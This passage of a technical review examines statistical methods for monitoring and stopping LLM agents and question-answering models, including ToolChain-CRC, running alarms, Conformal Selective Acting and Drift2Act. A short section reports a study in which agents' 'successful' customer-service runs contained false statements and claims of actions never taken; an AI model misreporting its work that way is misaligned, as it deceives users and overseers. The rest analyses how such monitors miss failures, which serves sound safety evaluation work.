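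Their remedy is to calibrate each type of field separately, which requires enough examples of each. With n examples, the smallest limit the rule can certify is 1/(n + 1). An 8% limit therefore needs at least 12 examples and a 1% limit at least 99, even if none fails. Their data had at most 22 calibration examples for fields containing credentials. An airline that wanted a separate limit for refunds would have the same shortage.

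### Scoring every step

In ToolChain-CRC, a run includes the request, every search and tool call, their results, and the final response. The steps within a run usually depend on one another, since a bad search can lead to a bad tool call. This dependence doesn't invalidate the guarantee, which requires exchangeability only between complete runs.

Each step has two numbers between 0 and 1. The score S, computed while the agent is working, estimates how likely the step is to be wrong. For a search, it might be one minus the retriever's confidence. For a tool call, it might reflect an error message or a disagreement between two tools. The audited label Y records whether the step failed, and is assigned later using human review, known answers or validation programs.

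The method combines the step scores into one score for the run:

run score = 1 − ∏(1 − S)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all steps are multiplied. If the airline agent's fare search scores 0.10, its reservation lookup 0.05 and its final answer 0.02, the run scores 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.16. This would be the probability that at least one step fails if the scores were accurate and the steps independent. The system accepts the run if its score is at or below the threshold.

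The formula gives longer runs higher scores, even when each step scores low. Twenty steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.64, higher than a single step that scores 0.50. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted average of the step scores, which avoids this but can give a low score to a run that contains a dangerous step. With equal weights, a run with one step at 0.90 and nineteen at zero scores only 0.045.

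The audited labels combine in the same way, so a single failed step marks the whole run as a failure. If an agent retrieves the wrong page, notices, and then finds the right one, the run still counts as a failure. If the airline cares only about errors that reach the customer, it has to write its audit rule so that corrected mistakes don't count. Otherwise it will intervene in runs that would have ended well.

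### What a final-answer check misses

A check that looks only at the final response can miss a failure earlier in the run. Opoku and Banahene express this as a sum:

accepted-failure rate = accepted runs with a visibly wrong answer + accepted runs with a sound-looking answer but an upstream failure

Both terms are shares of all runs. Suppose the airline accepts 700 of 1,000 runs. In 30 of the accepted runs the final answer is visibly wrong, and in another 60 it looks fine but rests on an outdated fare rule. Someone who audits only final answers will report 3%, well within the 8% target, but the true rate is 9%, which exceeds it.

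Similar hidden failures are common in tests with large language models. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a customer-service test, for broken rules, false statements and claims about actions that the agent never took. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. Counting these runs as failures lowered GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks from 60% to 44%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 40% to 9%. A GPT-5 judge found the violations, and a manual check of all 131 affected airline runs confirmed about 94% of them. Many of the violations were misstatements to the customer, which a check of the whole conversation could have caught but a check of the final state of the database could not.

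Opoku and Banahene conclude that the score must take retrieval and tool use into account. The guarantee holds for any score, though, as long as runs remain exchangeable and the audited labels cover the whole run. Even the earlier lottery, which stopped 60% of runs at random, has an accepted-failure rate of 8%. A final-answer score calibrated against whole-run labels would also meet the target, but it would have to stop more runs than a score that reflected upstream failures.

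### Choosing among the safe thresholds

Several thresholds usually satisfy the rule. In this hypothetical calibration set of 99 runs, the first three do, and the last does not.

| Threshold | Runs accepted | Accepted failures | Corrected risk | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 62 | 4 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.30 | 75 | 7 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.40 | 84 | 11 | 12% | 15% |

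To choose among the safe thresholds, ToolChain-CRC minimises

accepted-failure rate + η × intervention rate

where η is the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of an accepted failure. At the airline's earlier prices of 5 for a review and 100 for a failed rebooking, η is 0.05, and the best choice is 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.20 would accept 22 more runs, of which 3 (14%) fail, well above the 5% at which review pays for itself. With η at 0.2 the choice moves to 0.20, and with η at 0.5 it moves to 0.30. At that last price the formula alone would prefer 0.40, but the risk limit rules it out.

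The selected threshold is never higher than the highest safe one, so the guarantee still holds when the threshold is chosen to minimize the penalty. A small η can still lead to very frequent intervention. If η is zero, interventions carry no penalty, and the best policy is to stop every run that might fail.

### When the intervention is another search

ToolChain-CRC assigns zero loss to every intervention, including a repeated search. Zero loss is reasonable for abstention if the only harm considered is a wrong answer. For escalation, it assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. For a repeated search, it leaves out any wrong answer that follows, as in the earlier example of counting retries.

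Counting those wrong answers would close the gap but could break monotonicity, because a second search can make an otherwise successful run fail. In that case, raising the threshold would skip the search and lower the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the calibration rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one calibration run hardly affects the resulting risk.

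A simpler solution is to treat extra searches as steps within the run and apply the threshold only to the final result. But under the product formula, an additional step can never lower a run's score. If the first search scores 0.60, the run will score at least 0.60 however good the second search is. Repeated retrieval can lower the score only if the developer removes the replaced search from the calculation, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

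### Drift weights and the drift margin

When conditions change, old runs are no longer exchangeable with new ones. ToolChain-CRC therefore gives more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble current runs. A calibration run's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the current runs, measured on features such as the request, evidence and tool calls.

Heavy weighting leaves less evidence, which the effective sample size measures:

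effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

One hundred equally weighted runs have an effective size of 100. If 10 of them carry half the total weight and the other 90 share the rest, it falls to 36.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighting can restore an exact guarantee when only the mix of cases has changed and the weights reflect how much more or less common each kind of case has become. If refund requests double, for example, past refund runs should count double relative to the others. ToolChain-CRC's weights measure similarity instead, so this result doesn't apply to them. Neither kind of weight helps if the same request now fails more often than before, for example because a fare database has started returning bad prices.

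ToolChain-CRC therefore offers an approximate guarantee, which depends on the assumption that risk changes gradually as runs become less similar. It reports how far this assumption is being stretched as a drift margin:

drift margin = L × D + √(log(m/δ) / (2 × effective sample size))

D is the distance between current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L is an estimate of how fast the failure rate changes with that distance. The square-root term allows for sampling error, where m is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the tolerated chance that the calculation is wrong. The margin is roughly how far the true accepted-failure rate might exceed the calibrated one.

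Opoku and Banahene tested the margin on a simulated stream of tasks whose second half had weaker retrieval and noisier tools. They estimated L as 0.246, the 90th percentile of the slopes observed when comparing windows of 60 runs from the first half. After the shift, the median margin was 0.675. Adding that to the target of 0.08 gives a bound that allows about 75% of accepted runs to fail, which is useless as a guarantee. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ at 5%, sampling error would account for only about 0.07 of the margin, so nearly all of it comes from the measured drift.

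The observed accepted-failure rate in that half was 0.003, but the system intervened on 97.7% of runs. Because it accepted only 2.3%, the rate could not have exceeded 0.023 even if every accepted run had failed. This limit is much tighter than the drift theorem's and requires no assumptions. The selective risk, meaning the share of accepted runs that failed, was about 13% (0.003 / 0.023).

Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning, not a certificate. They advise operators with a large margin to abstain more, collect new calibration runs or report that the system is outside the range its data supports. Only new calibration runs can bring the intervention rate back down. L comes entirely from the period before the shift, so it may be far too low if the system begins to fail in a new way.

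### The running alarm

The threshold applies to a run's overall score. ToolChain-CRC adds an alarm that is meant to stop a risky run earlier. The alarm works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the accepted-failure rate is above the target. If the rate is within the target, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the alarm is set to sound at 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

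The version in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) is easy to calculate. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + stake × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for an accepted failure and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.08 and a stake of 2, an accepted failure multiplies the money by 2.84 and any other run multiplies it by 0.84. Three accepted failures in a row take the money from 1 to almost 23 and trigger the alarm. If the accepted-failure rate has risen to 20%, the money reaches 20 after about 43 runs at its average rate of growth.

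The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed detections. If the gambler stakes nothing, for example, the alarm never sounds, even when the risk is too high. With a stake of 2, the gambler's money tends to shrink even when the accepted-failure rate is 12%, which is 1.5 times the target, so the alarm may never sound. The best stake for that rate is about 0.54, and detection would still typically take about 300 runs. Timans and colleagues give bounds on the time to detection, but only under extra conditions.

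The alarm also can't detect a system that has begun to stop too often. A stopped run has zero loss, so the gambler only loses money as the intervention rate approaches 100%. To detect this drift, an operator needs a separate limit on the intervention rate.

The alarm is also limited by when the losses become known. Timans and colleagues assume that the true outcome is known after each decision. Opoku and Banahene's alarm also uses realised risk, yet they say the audited labels arrive later. Some tool errors are obvious at once, but nobody knows during the run whether a fluent answer rests on an outdated rule. With audited labels, the alarm can monitor a series of finished runs, but only as fast as they are audited. To stop a run in progress, it must use the step scores instead, and then the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the scores don't overstate the risk.

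Other methods avoid the problem by using outcomes only from past runs. *E-valuator* (2025) compares a run's sequence of scores with those of earlier successful and unsuccessful runs, and raises an alarm when it looks much more like the unsuccessful ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that when this comparison is estimated from data, the false-alarm limit holds for most calibration samples but not all. An alarm designed to work without labels can also be slow because it must rely on a cautious lower estimate of the risk, as *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) acknowledges of its own method.

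In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and derive limits on missed failures as well as false stops. Their monitor learns simple rules about visible events, such as tool errors and repeated actions. They trained it on 180 runs of a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, and tested it on 120 more. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Selective risk fell only from 81.7% with no monitor to 78.4%, although stopping early saved 34% of the tokens. A monitor can therefore have a formal limit on missed failures and still miss 70% of them.

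### Experiments with simulated and scripted agents

Opoku and Banahene compare three main policies. The first calibrates a final-answer score, the second calibrates a whole-run score and keeps its threshold fixed, and the third is full ToolChain-CRC, with drift weights and a correction for effective sample size. In every experiment, retrieval becomes harder partway through, and the target is 0.08. Each cell below gives the accepted-failure rate after the shift, then the intervention rate.

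| Experiment | Final answer | Whole run, fixed | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 0.104 / 0.568 | 0.013 / 0.643 | 0.006 / 0.677 |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.004 / 0.813 | 0.003 / 0.852 |
| Retrieval from SQuAD | 0.317 / 0.451 | 0.000 / 0.684 | 0.000 / 0.686 |
| Question answering on SQuAD | 0.122 / 0.588 | 0.010 / 0.550 | 0.010 / 0.581 |

SQuAD is a public set of questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. In the last two experiments, a program has to find that passage among distractors, and the shift adds more distractors.

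The two numbers in a cell don't always cover the same runs. In both simulations, the intervention rate covers the whole stream, while the accepted-failure rate covers only the part after the shift. The paper doesn't specify the period for the SQuAD intervention rates. Dividing the accepted-failure rate by the coverage implied by the intervention rate would therefore give the wrong selective risk for the simulations, and might for SQuAD.

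The question-answering experiment is the best evidence for scoring whole runs. The fixed whole-run policy cut the accepted-failure rate from 0.122 to 0.010 while intervening slightly less often than the final-answer check. In the other three rows, lower failure rates came with more interventions. The drift weights and the sample-size correction made little difference in any of the four. When Opoku and Banahene repeated the two simulations with 20 random seeds, replacing the fixed policy with the full method lowered the average accepted-failure rate from 0.024 to 0.019 in one and from 0.006 to 0.005 in the other.

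Rates this far below the 8% target suggest that the systems stopped more runs than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when runs are independent and failures are common enough, the calibration rule lands within 2/(n + 1) of the target on average. With 99 calibration runs, a well-calibrated policy would therefore average between 6% and 8%. After the shift, harder tasks raised the whole-run scores, so a threshold set on easier tasks stopped far more runs than the limit required.

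### The live benchmark

The final experiment runs an actual agent loop on SQuAD passages. The agent classifies the request, retrieves a passage, sometimes calls a counting tool, checks whether the passage supports the answer, and answers or intervenes. After the shift, there are more tool tasks and distractors. The accepted-failure rate and the intervention rate both describe the shifted half, so the other measures can be derived from them. The table gives these measures per 1,000 tasks.

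| | Final-answer check | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 564 | 864 |
| Accepted and wrong | 355 | 55 |
| Accepted and correct | 81 | 81 |
| Accepted-failure rate | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| Intervention rate | 56.4% | 86.4% |
| Selective risk | 81% | 40% |

ToolChain-CRC stopped 300 more tasks per 1,000 and accepted 300 fewer failures, so the extra interventions did not reduce the number of correct answers accepted. It met its target of 8%, but 40% of the answers it accepted were wrong. An operator who wants to make promises about the answers customers receive needs a limit on selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Conformal Selective Acting is designed to provide that limit.

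Almost all of ToolChain-CRC's interventions on the shifted tasks were necessary, even though it intervened on 86% of them. Retrieval failed on 91.4% of these tasks, so at most 86 in every 1,000 could have succeeded by the paper's definition. ToolChain-CRC completed 81 of those 86, so no more than about 5 of its 864 stops were unnecessary. Stopping the same share at random would have left an accepted-failure rate of at least 12%, so the score also distinguished good runs from bad ones.

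The benchmark is weak evidence that final-answer checks miss upstream faults when the answer itself is acceptable. Final answers failed on 90.2% of tasks, which leaves 98 per 1,000 with an acceptable answer. The final-answer check accepted 81 tasks with no failure at all, so at most 17 of the 355 failures it accepted could have combined an acceptable answer with an upstream fault. In at least 338, the final answer itself was wrong. The main problem was that the final-answer score stopped working after the shift.

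Scoring whole runs didn't solve that problem by itself either. The fixed whole-run policy had an accepted-failure rate of 0.229, worse than the 0.145 of a policy that used only the prompt and retrieval. It stopped too few runs here, whereas in the simulations it had stopped too many after the shift. A fixed threshold can err in either direction, depending on whether the scores rise with the true risk.

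The full method met the target, but its drift theorem doesn't guarantee that result. The effective sample size averaged about 321. With δ at 5% and only four candidate thresholds, the allowance for sampling error is 0.083, so the theorem would require a calibrated risk below zero. With 100 candidates, reducing the allowance to 0.08 would take almost 600 effective runs. The 5.5% is therefore an observed result on one stream of tasks.

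When an agent's retrieval fails nine times in ten, improving the retriever matters more than improving the threshold. At the airline's prices and with perfect reviewers, ToolChain-CRC's policy would cost 9,820 per 1,000 tasks, compared with 5,000 for sending every task to staff.

### The seven-item reporting protocol

Opoku and Banahene propose seven things any evaluation of this kind should report, but their own paper covers some much better than others.

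| Item | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| The target and the exact risk it limits | Both, throughout |
| Accepted-failure rate after the shift | In every experiment |
| Intervention rate | In most experiments, but over the whole stream in the two simulations and not for the 20-seed repeats |
| Sources of risk | Failure rates for retrieval, tools and final answers in the live benchmark |
| Drift score and effective sample size | Effective sample sizes for the drift test and the live benchmark |
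| L, the drift distance and the drift margin | L and the margin, for the drift test |
| Results at several targets | For one simulation, at targets from 0.02 to 0.15 |

The check at several targets repeats the simulation of retrieval and tools. At the usual target of 0.08, the final-answer policy has an accepted-failure rate of 0.206. That is about twice its rate in the original experiment (0.104), in a test of the method's components (0.111), and on average over 20 seeds (0.102). The paper doesn't explain the difference.

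The protocol includes an overall intervention rate but no breakdown by type of intervention. Abstentions, extra searches, calls to a safer tool and human reviews all count equally in both the experiments and the cost formula, although some use far more resources than others. None of the experiments tests repeated retrieval separately, so they don't show how often it prevents a run from failing. The protocol also doesn't include how many stops were warranted, and without the retrieval failure rate nobody could have judged whether the 86.4% was excessive.

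The agents in the experiments are scripts with deterministic tools, and none of the experiments used a commercial language model. The results are therefore easy to reproduce, but they don't show how well the step scores would work on a model that makes plausible mistakes.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calibration rule to each action of phone agents built on real models. A trained model scores each proposed tap or swipe, and a second model decides whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider, or abort. The rate of unnecessary intervention was 19.23% on 150 harmful tasks and 0.42% on 150 benign ones, a difference that ToolChain-CRC's pooled rate can't show. CORA handled 79.8% of harmful tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard, but its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher (4.4% against 3.6%).

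With a 1% limit, Feng and colleagues' formula keeps harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions, although they describe it as 1% of the actions the agent carries out autonomously. If the agent executes only half of what it proposes, 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. A per-action limit can also allow much more risk over a whole task, since twenty proposed actions at 1% each could add up to a 20% chance of harm. ToolChain-CRC avoids that accumulation by calibrating on complete runs.

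## Controlling errors in a changing stream with Conformal Selective Acting

ToolChain-CRC limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, so it met an 8% target even though 40% of the answers it released were wrong. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead caps the share of released answers that are wrong, for a model that keeps changing.

The paper's example is a regional hospital that runs its own clinical question-answering model because it is not allowed to send patient data to an outside service. The hospital fine-tunes the model on its own cases and updates it every week. A rule-based checker tests each answer for a wrong dosage, a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug) or a bad guideline citation. Under the hospital's contract, the checker may flag at most 5% of the released answers, and this limit must hold whenever anyone looks.

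### A cap that has to hold at every moment

Many adaptive methods guarantee only that the error rate will approach its target in the long run. Suppose 10% of the hospital's first 1,000 answers are wrong and 4.9% of the next 100,000. The overall error rate ends at 4.95%, but the running rate stays above the 5% cap for about the first 51,000 answers. A guarantee about the average across many hospitals doesn't keep each one under the cap either. If 19 hospitals have a 3% error rate and one has 43%, the average is exactly 5%.

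The contract requires an anytime-valid guarantee, one that holds with high probability at every moment of this hospital's own stream. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) provides one, but it limits failures as a share of all cases. When Khosravi and Huo adapted that method to a simulated stream with a 10% cap, failures stayed at 4.2% of all cases, but 14.7% of the released answers were wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the method released answers in only about 29% of cases.

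No method that releases answers can guarantee meeting the contract literally, because the error rate is 100% if the first released answer is wrong. The theorem for Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) therefore guarantees only that the error rate stays below the cap plus an allowance, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers. The main experiments also ignore the first 500 released answers in each stream. A hospital whose contract treats an early cluster of errors as a breach would get the least protection during that early period.

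### A running bet for each threshold

For each question, the model writes five answers and proposes the most common one. A confidence score is based mainly on the share of answers that agree. CSA has 15 candidate thresholds for this score, from strict to lenient, and at first it releases no answers.

Each threshold has its own gambler with 1 unit, like the one in ToolChain-CRC's alarm, except that this gambler bets that the error rate among the answers the threshold would release is below the cap. Each answer that passes the threshold multiplies the gambler's money by

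1 − stake × (error − cap)

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. With a cap of 20% and a stake of 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the money by 1.1 and an error multiplies it by 0.6. One error therefore cancels the gains from about five correct answers. An answer that the threshold would withhold leaves the money unchanged.

As with the alarm, a gambler whose bet is wrong has at most a 1-in-M chance of ever reaching M units, so reaching a large sum is evidence that the threshold is safe. CSA certifies a threshold when the gambler's money reaches a set level, then releases every answer that passes the most lenient certified threshold.

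The level depends on δ, the tolerated chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. The 15 thresholds share δ, and one version of CSA also resets all the bets at intervals, called epochs, and saves part of δ for later epochs. With δ at 0.05, the level for the first epoch is about 493 units, which 66 consecutive correct answers are enough to reach. The version that never resets needs 68.

Errors lengthen the wait. At the same stake, a threshold with a 5% error rate typically needs about 95 answers, one with 10% needs about 180, and one with 15% needs about 1,400. Above 15.7% the money tends to shrink, even though the threshold is still safe. CSA avoids that by adjusting the stake to the errors seen so far. This makes it slower at first, and even with no errors it needs just over 100 answers to certify a threshold. Khosravi and Huo prove that the wait grows with the inverse square of the gap between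 the error rate and the cap, so halving the gap quadruples the wait. They also prove that no other test can improve on this scaling.

### Checking the withheld answers

The bet on a lenient threshold depends on answers that CSA currently withholds, so the checker has to evaluate those too. According to the paper's appendix, if the checker evaluates only released answers, the bets on more lenient thresholds never change in value and the system stays at its current threshold indefinitely. In that case, a system without calibration data to certify a first threshold would never release anything.

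Over-abstention also can't be measured without these checks, because the released answers don't show whether a withheld one was right. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, CSA released 39.4% of the answers under a 20% cap. According to the checker, 11.4% of the released answers and 31.5% of all the model's answers were wrong. So of every 1,000 answers, CSA withheld 606, and 336 of those (55%) were right.

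When checking is expensive, an operator can check a random sample and give each result more weight. With a 10% sample, each result counts ten times as much, and the stakes are correspondingly smaller. Khosravi and Huo tested this on mathematics problems with a cap of 40% and 20 streams per setting.

| Share of answers checked | Answers before first certification | Answers released | Streams that broke the cap |
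|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The average final error rate was well under the cap in every row, so the violations happened earlier in the runs. They may be more common with sparse checking because the system releases fewer answers, which makes the running error rate fluctuate more.

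Withheld actions, such as a cancellation that an airline's agent was blocked from making, are harder to audit than withheld answers. Staff would have to review a random sample of the blocked proposals and decide what the agent should have done, and their mistakes would affect the bets.

### Never break the cap, never refuse everything

Khosravi and Huo judge each method by whether it stays within the cap throughout every repetition of a test and releases at least some answers.

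In the main experiment, CSA met both conditions on all eight benchmarks, with a mean action rate, or coverage, of 52.7%. Five simpler or adaptive methods exceeded the cap in every stream. Conformal risk control, the calibration rule behind ToolChain-CRC, refused everything on six benchmarks.

The last two columns of the table below follow from the published figures. The minimum withheld comes from a formula in Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*:

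minimum share withheld = (error rate of all answers − cap) / (1 − cap)

This is what a perfect score would achieve by withholding only wrong answers, and no method can meet the cap while withholding less.

| Benchmark | Cap | Error rate of all answers | Released | Wrong among released | Minimum withheld | Right among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 20% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11.4% | 14% | 55% |
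| PubMedQA (biomedical papers) | 20% | 23.9% | 63.5% | 15.1% | 5% | 61% |
| TAT-QA (financial arithmetic) | 20% | 25.7% | 49.9% | 8.2% | 7% | 57% |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 20% | 21.0% | 28.9% | 6.7% | 1% | 73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5% | 5.0% | 71.7% | 2.6% | 0% | 89% |
| HEAD-QA (health exam) | 20% | 26.0% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 8% | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10% | 10.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 87% |
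| CaseHOLD (law) | 25% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 20.3% | 12% | 52% |

On every benchmark, more than half of the withheld answers were right. On MedNLI, withholding about 13 wrong answers in every 1,000 would have met the cap, but CSA withheld 711 in every 1,000. Much of the excess probably comes from a score that ranks answers poorly. On TAT-QA, for example, CSA released about half the answers at caps of 15%, 20% and 25%, then 93.3% at a cap of 30%. The score is the agreement among five samples, which can take only a few values, so there may be no useful threshold between those two release rates.

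The choice of caps also favours CSA. Khosravi and Huo tried six caps from 5% to 30% and featured the smallest at which at least one of the three competing methods with fixed, calibrated thresholds did not refuse. On HEAD-QA and ARC-Challenge, however, all three refused at the featured cap. Across all six caps, CSA stayed within the cap in all 480 streams, but it refused everything in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and cap. At 5%, the figure in the hospital's contract, it released nothing on seven of the eight benchmarks, including all the medical ones.

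Requiring zero violations is also stricter than the theorem's guarantee, which allows up to a 20% chance of failure at the experiments' setting of δ = 0.10. NEX-Conf, a competing method that reweights past cases to resemble current ones, released 76% of answers on average at the featured caps and exceeded the cap in 5 of 80 streams. An operator who could tolerate that violation rate might prefer NEX-Conf to CSA at those caps. Over all six caps, however, NEX-Conf exceeded the cap in 142 of 480 streams.

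### Trials with a model that keeps learning

In the live trials, the model answered 100 new questions per round, and Khosravi and Huo then fine-tuned it on the answers the checker had passed. They tested five combinations of model and benchmark on a total of 10,300 questions. At the featured caps, CSA released between 52.0% and 90.9% of the answers, with no recorded violation in 100 streams. On MedQA, where the cap was 25%, it released 52.0% of the answers with a 19.8% error rate. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which moves its threshold after each outcome, released 91.4% on the same benchmark, but its final error rate was 26.0% and it exceeded the cap in all 20 streams.

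These streams change less than streams from live use would. Khosravi and Huo reshuffled the recorded answers to make each stream five times longer, which mixed answers from early and late versions of the model and removed most of the gradual change.

On HEAD-QA, the 30% cap was above the model's error rate of 28.5%, so a system could eventually meet it by releasing everything. ACI released 99.9% of the answers without a violation, and CSA released 90.9%. With a 25% cap, CSA released nothing. A fixed threshold released 82.3% and finished with an error rate of 24.0%, but it exceeded the cap at some point in 15 of the 20 streams.

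CSA refused because the error rate was only one point below the cap. Even with the ideal stake, certifying a threshold with a 24% error rate under a 25% cap takes about 20,000 answers that pass that threshold, and these streams had only 20,000 questions. A small change in the cap can therefore move the intervention rate from 9% to 100%.

The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, is weaker than the violation count suggests. The cap was 40%, but CSA's running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one stream, even after the first 500 releases. The paper counts no violation because it includes the theorem's allowance in this trial. Yet the same table records 12 violations in 20 streams for a fixed threshold whose running error rate never went above 44.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The overall cap also didn't prevent a high error rate on the hardest problems, where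 CSA released only 6% of its answers but 49% of those were wrong.

### Sixteen orderings

To simulate drift, Khosravi and Huo sorted the MedQA and GSM8K questions by confidence score and arranged them in difficult sequences, such as easy questions first and hard ones last. Different orderings and caps gave 16 test cells with ten streams each. In the table, a method counts as breaking the cap in a cell if it did so in any of the ten streams. The last column is the number of cells in which the method met both conditions.

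| Method | Broke the cap | Refused everything | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| NEX-Conf | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| SAOCP (adaptive threshold) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| ACI (adaptive threshold) | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive-Tuning | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The adaptive methods failed only by intervening too little. ACI, for example, kept releasing answers in every cell but broke the cap in 135 of 160 streams. CSA never broke the cap and failed only by abstaining too much, releasing no answers in nine cells, more than half of the total. Khosravi and Huo write in their abstract that CSA met both conditions in every cell, but the results in those nine cells contradict this.

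A simple baseline called Naive-Tuning met both conditions in as many cells as CSA. The two methods fail differently in the other nine cells, and which failure is worse depends on what happens to withheld answers. If CSA refuses everything on MedQA, 68.5% of the answers it withholds are right. Sending all 1,000 answers to staff who review them perfectly would cost 5,000 at the airline's prices (5 per review and 100 per error), while releasing them all would cost 31,500. If no one reviews the withheld answers, users lose 685 correct ones.

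CSA's mean error rate over the 16 cells was 3.2%, the lowest of any method, but this average counts each cell where it released no answers as 0%. In the seven cells where it released answers, the mean was about 7.3%.

Drift probably caused few of the refusals. Eight of the 16 cells use MedQA with a cap of 5% or 10%, and CSA refuses everything at those caps even when the questions come in random order. Three of the 16 cells use random order. The orderings also test only one kind of drift, a change in the mix of easy and hard questions. At a given confidence score, the model is about as likely to be wrong late in the stream as early. None of the sequences simulates a model that becomes confidently wrong, which would make the score unreliable.

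Kotte found a similar contrast when applying thresholds set on one data set to another. Fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that received the outcome of every answer certified nothing on any of the 16, but released 65% to 97% of answers on streams where the target was achievable. ACI also failed on 14 transfers, which Kotte attributes to it receiving outcomes only for released answers. The ACI result is doubtful because the update rule, as printed, makes release easier after an error instead of harder.

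### A reliable checker and a stable model

If the hospital's checker is automatic, fast and reliable, the hospital could run it before release and withhold every answer that fails, without needing a threshold. In the paper's timing test on mathematics problems, checking an answer took 59 microseconds and generating it took about 17 seconds. But the benchmark checkers compare each answer with a known solution, which a deployed system doesn't have.

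CSA is more useful when the outcome becomes known only after release, for instance when a pharmacist later reviews the answer. The method allows for delayed results, but the theory assumes that they are always correct, and a human reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Khosravi and Huo simulated an unreliable checker by reversing up to 20% of its results at random. The share of answers released fell from 59.8% to 35.0%, and the error rate stayed below the 30% cap. But random reversals are a mild test. When most answers are right, they mainly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the system more cautious. A checker that overlooks errors makes it less cautious. If the checker misses half of the errors and flags 5% of answers, 10% are actually wrong.

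The guarantee also requires that a threshold, once safe, stays safe. In the version of CSA that Khosravi and Huo deploy, certification is permanent, so the system keeps releasing answers even if a weekly update makes the model worse. The version with epochs limits the damage by revoking all certificates at each reset. The system then withholds every answer until it certifies a threshold again, which takes about 100 to 400 answers. With the recommended epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 answers, this withholding alone produces an intervention rate of 5% to 40%. For models that change quickly, the paper recommends epochs of 200 to 500 answers, and some of these epochs could end before the system releases anything.

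Each reset also increases the amount of evidence required, because later epochs must share what remains of δ. If the hospital reset the bets after every weekly update, certifying a threshold in week 52 would take 148 consecutive correct answers at the earlier stake, up from 66 in the first week.

The cap itself can react slowly to a decline in accuracy because the running error rate includes every answer since deployment. Suppose the hospital has released 10,000 answers with a 2% error rate when an update raises the error rate on new answers to 8%. It could release another 10,000 before the running rate passed 5%.

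### Repairs, handoff and rollback in Drift2Act

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a system that measures the error rate over only the latest 1,024 cases. In the hospital example, the measured rate would pass 5% after about 512 cases at the new error rate. Besides releasing or withholding an answer, the system can try to repair the model.

It works as follows:

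1. **Monitor.** Drift2Act compares recent inputs and the model's confidence with a reference period. From these it estimates whether the inputs have changed, the correct answers to the same inputs have changed, or only one subgroup is affected.
2. **Audit.** It requests correct labels for a random sample of recent cases. The error rate in the sample plus an allowance for sampling error gives an upper bound on the current error rate.
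3. **Repair.** If the bound is at or below the 20% target, the model keeps working. Drift2Act may recalibrate its confidence, adapt it to recent inputs or request more labels, depending on the suspected kind of drift.
4. **Hand off and restore.** If the bound is above the target, cases go to a fallback such as human review. Drift2Act then schedules a rollback to an earlier version of the model or, if it has rolled back too recently, retraining.

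In the paper's cost units, a handoff costs 0.3, adaptation 1, a rollback 1.5 and retraining 12. The table shows results on Camelyon17, a task of finding tumours in tissue images, where switching between hospitals causes drift. A violation is a time step with an error rate above 20%. The last column is the share of time steps in which the system intervened although the error rate was already below the target.

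| Method | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Abstain when unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 14% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

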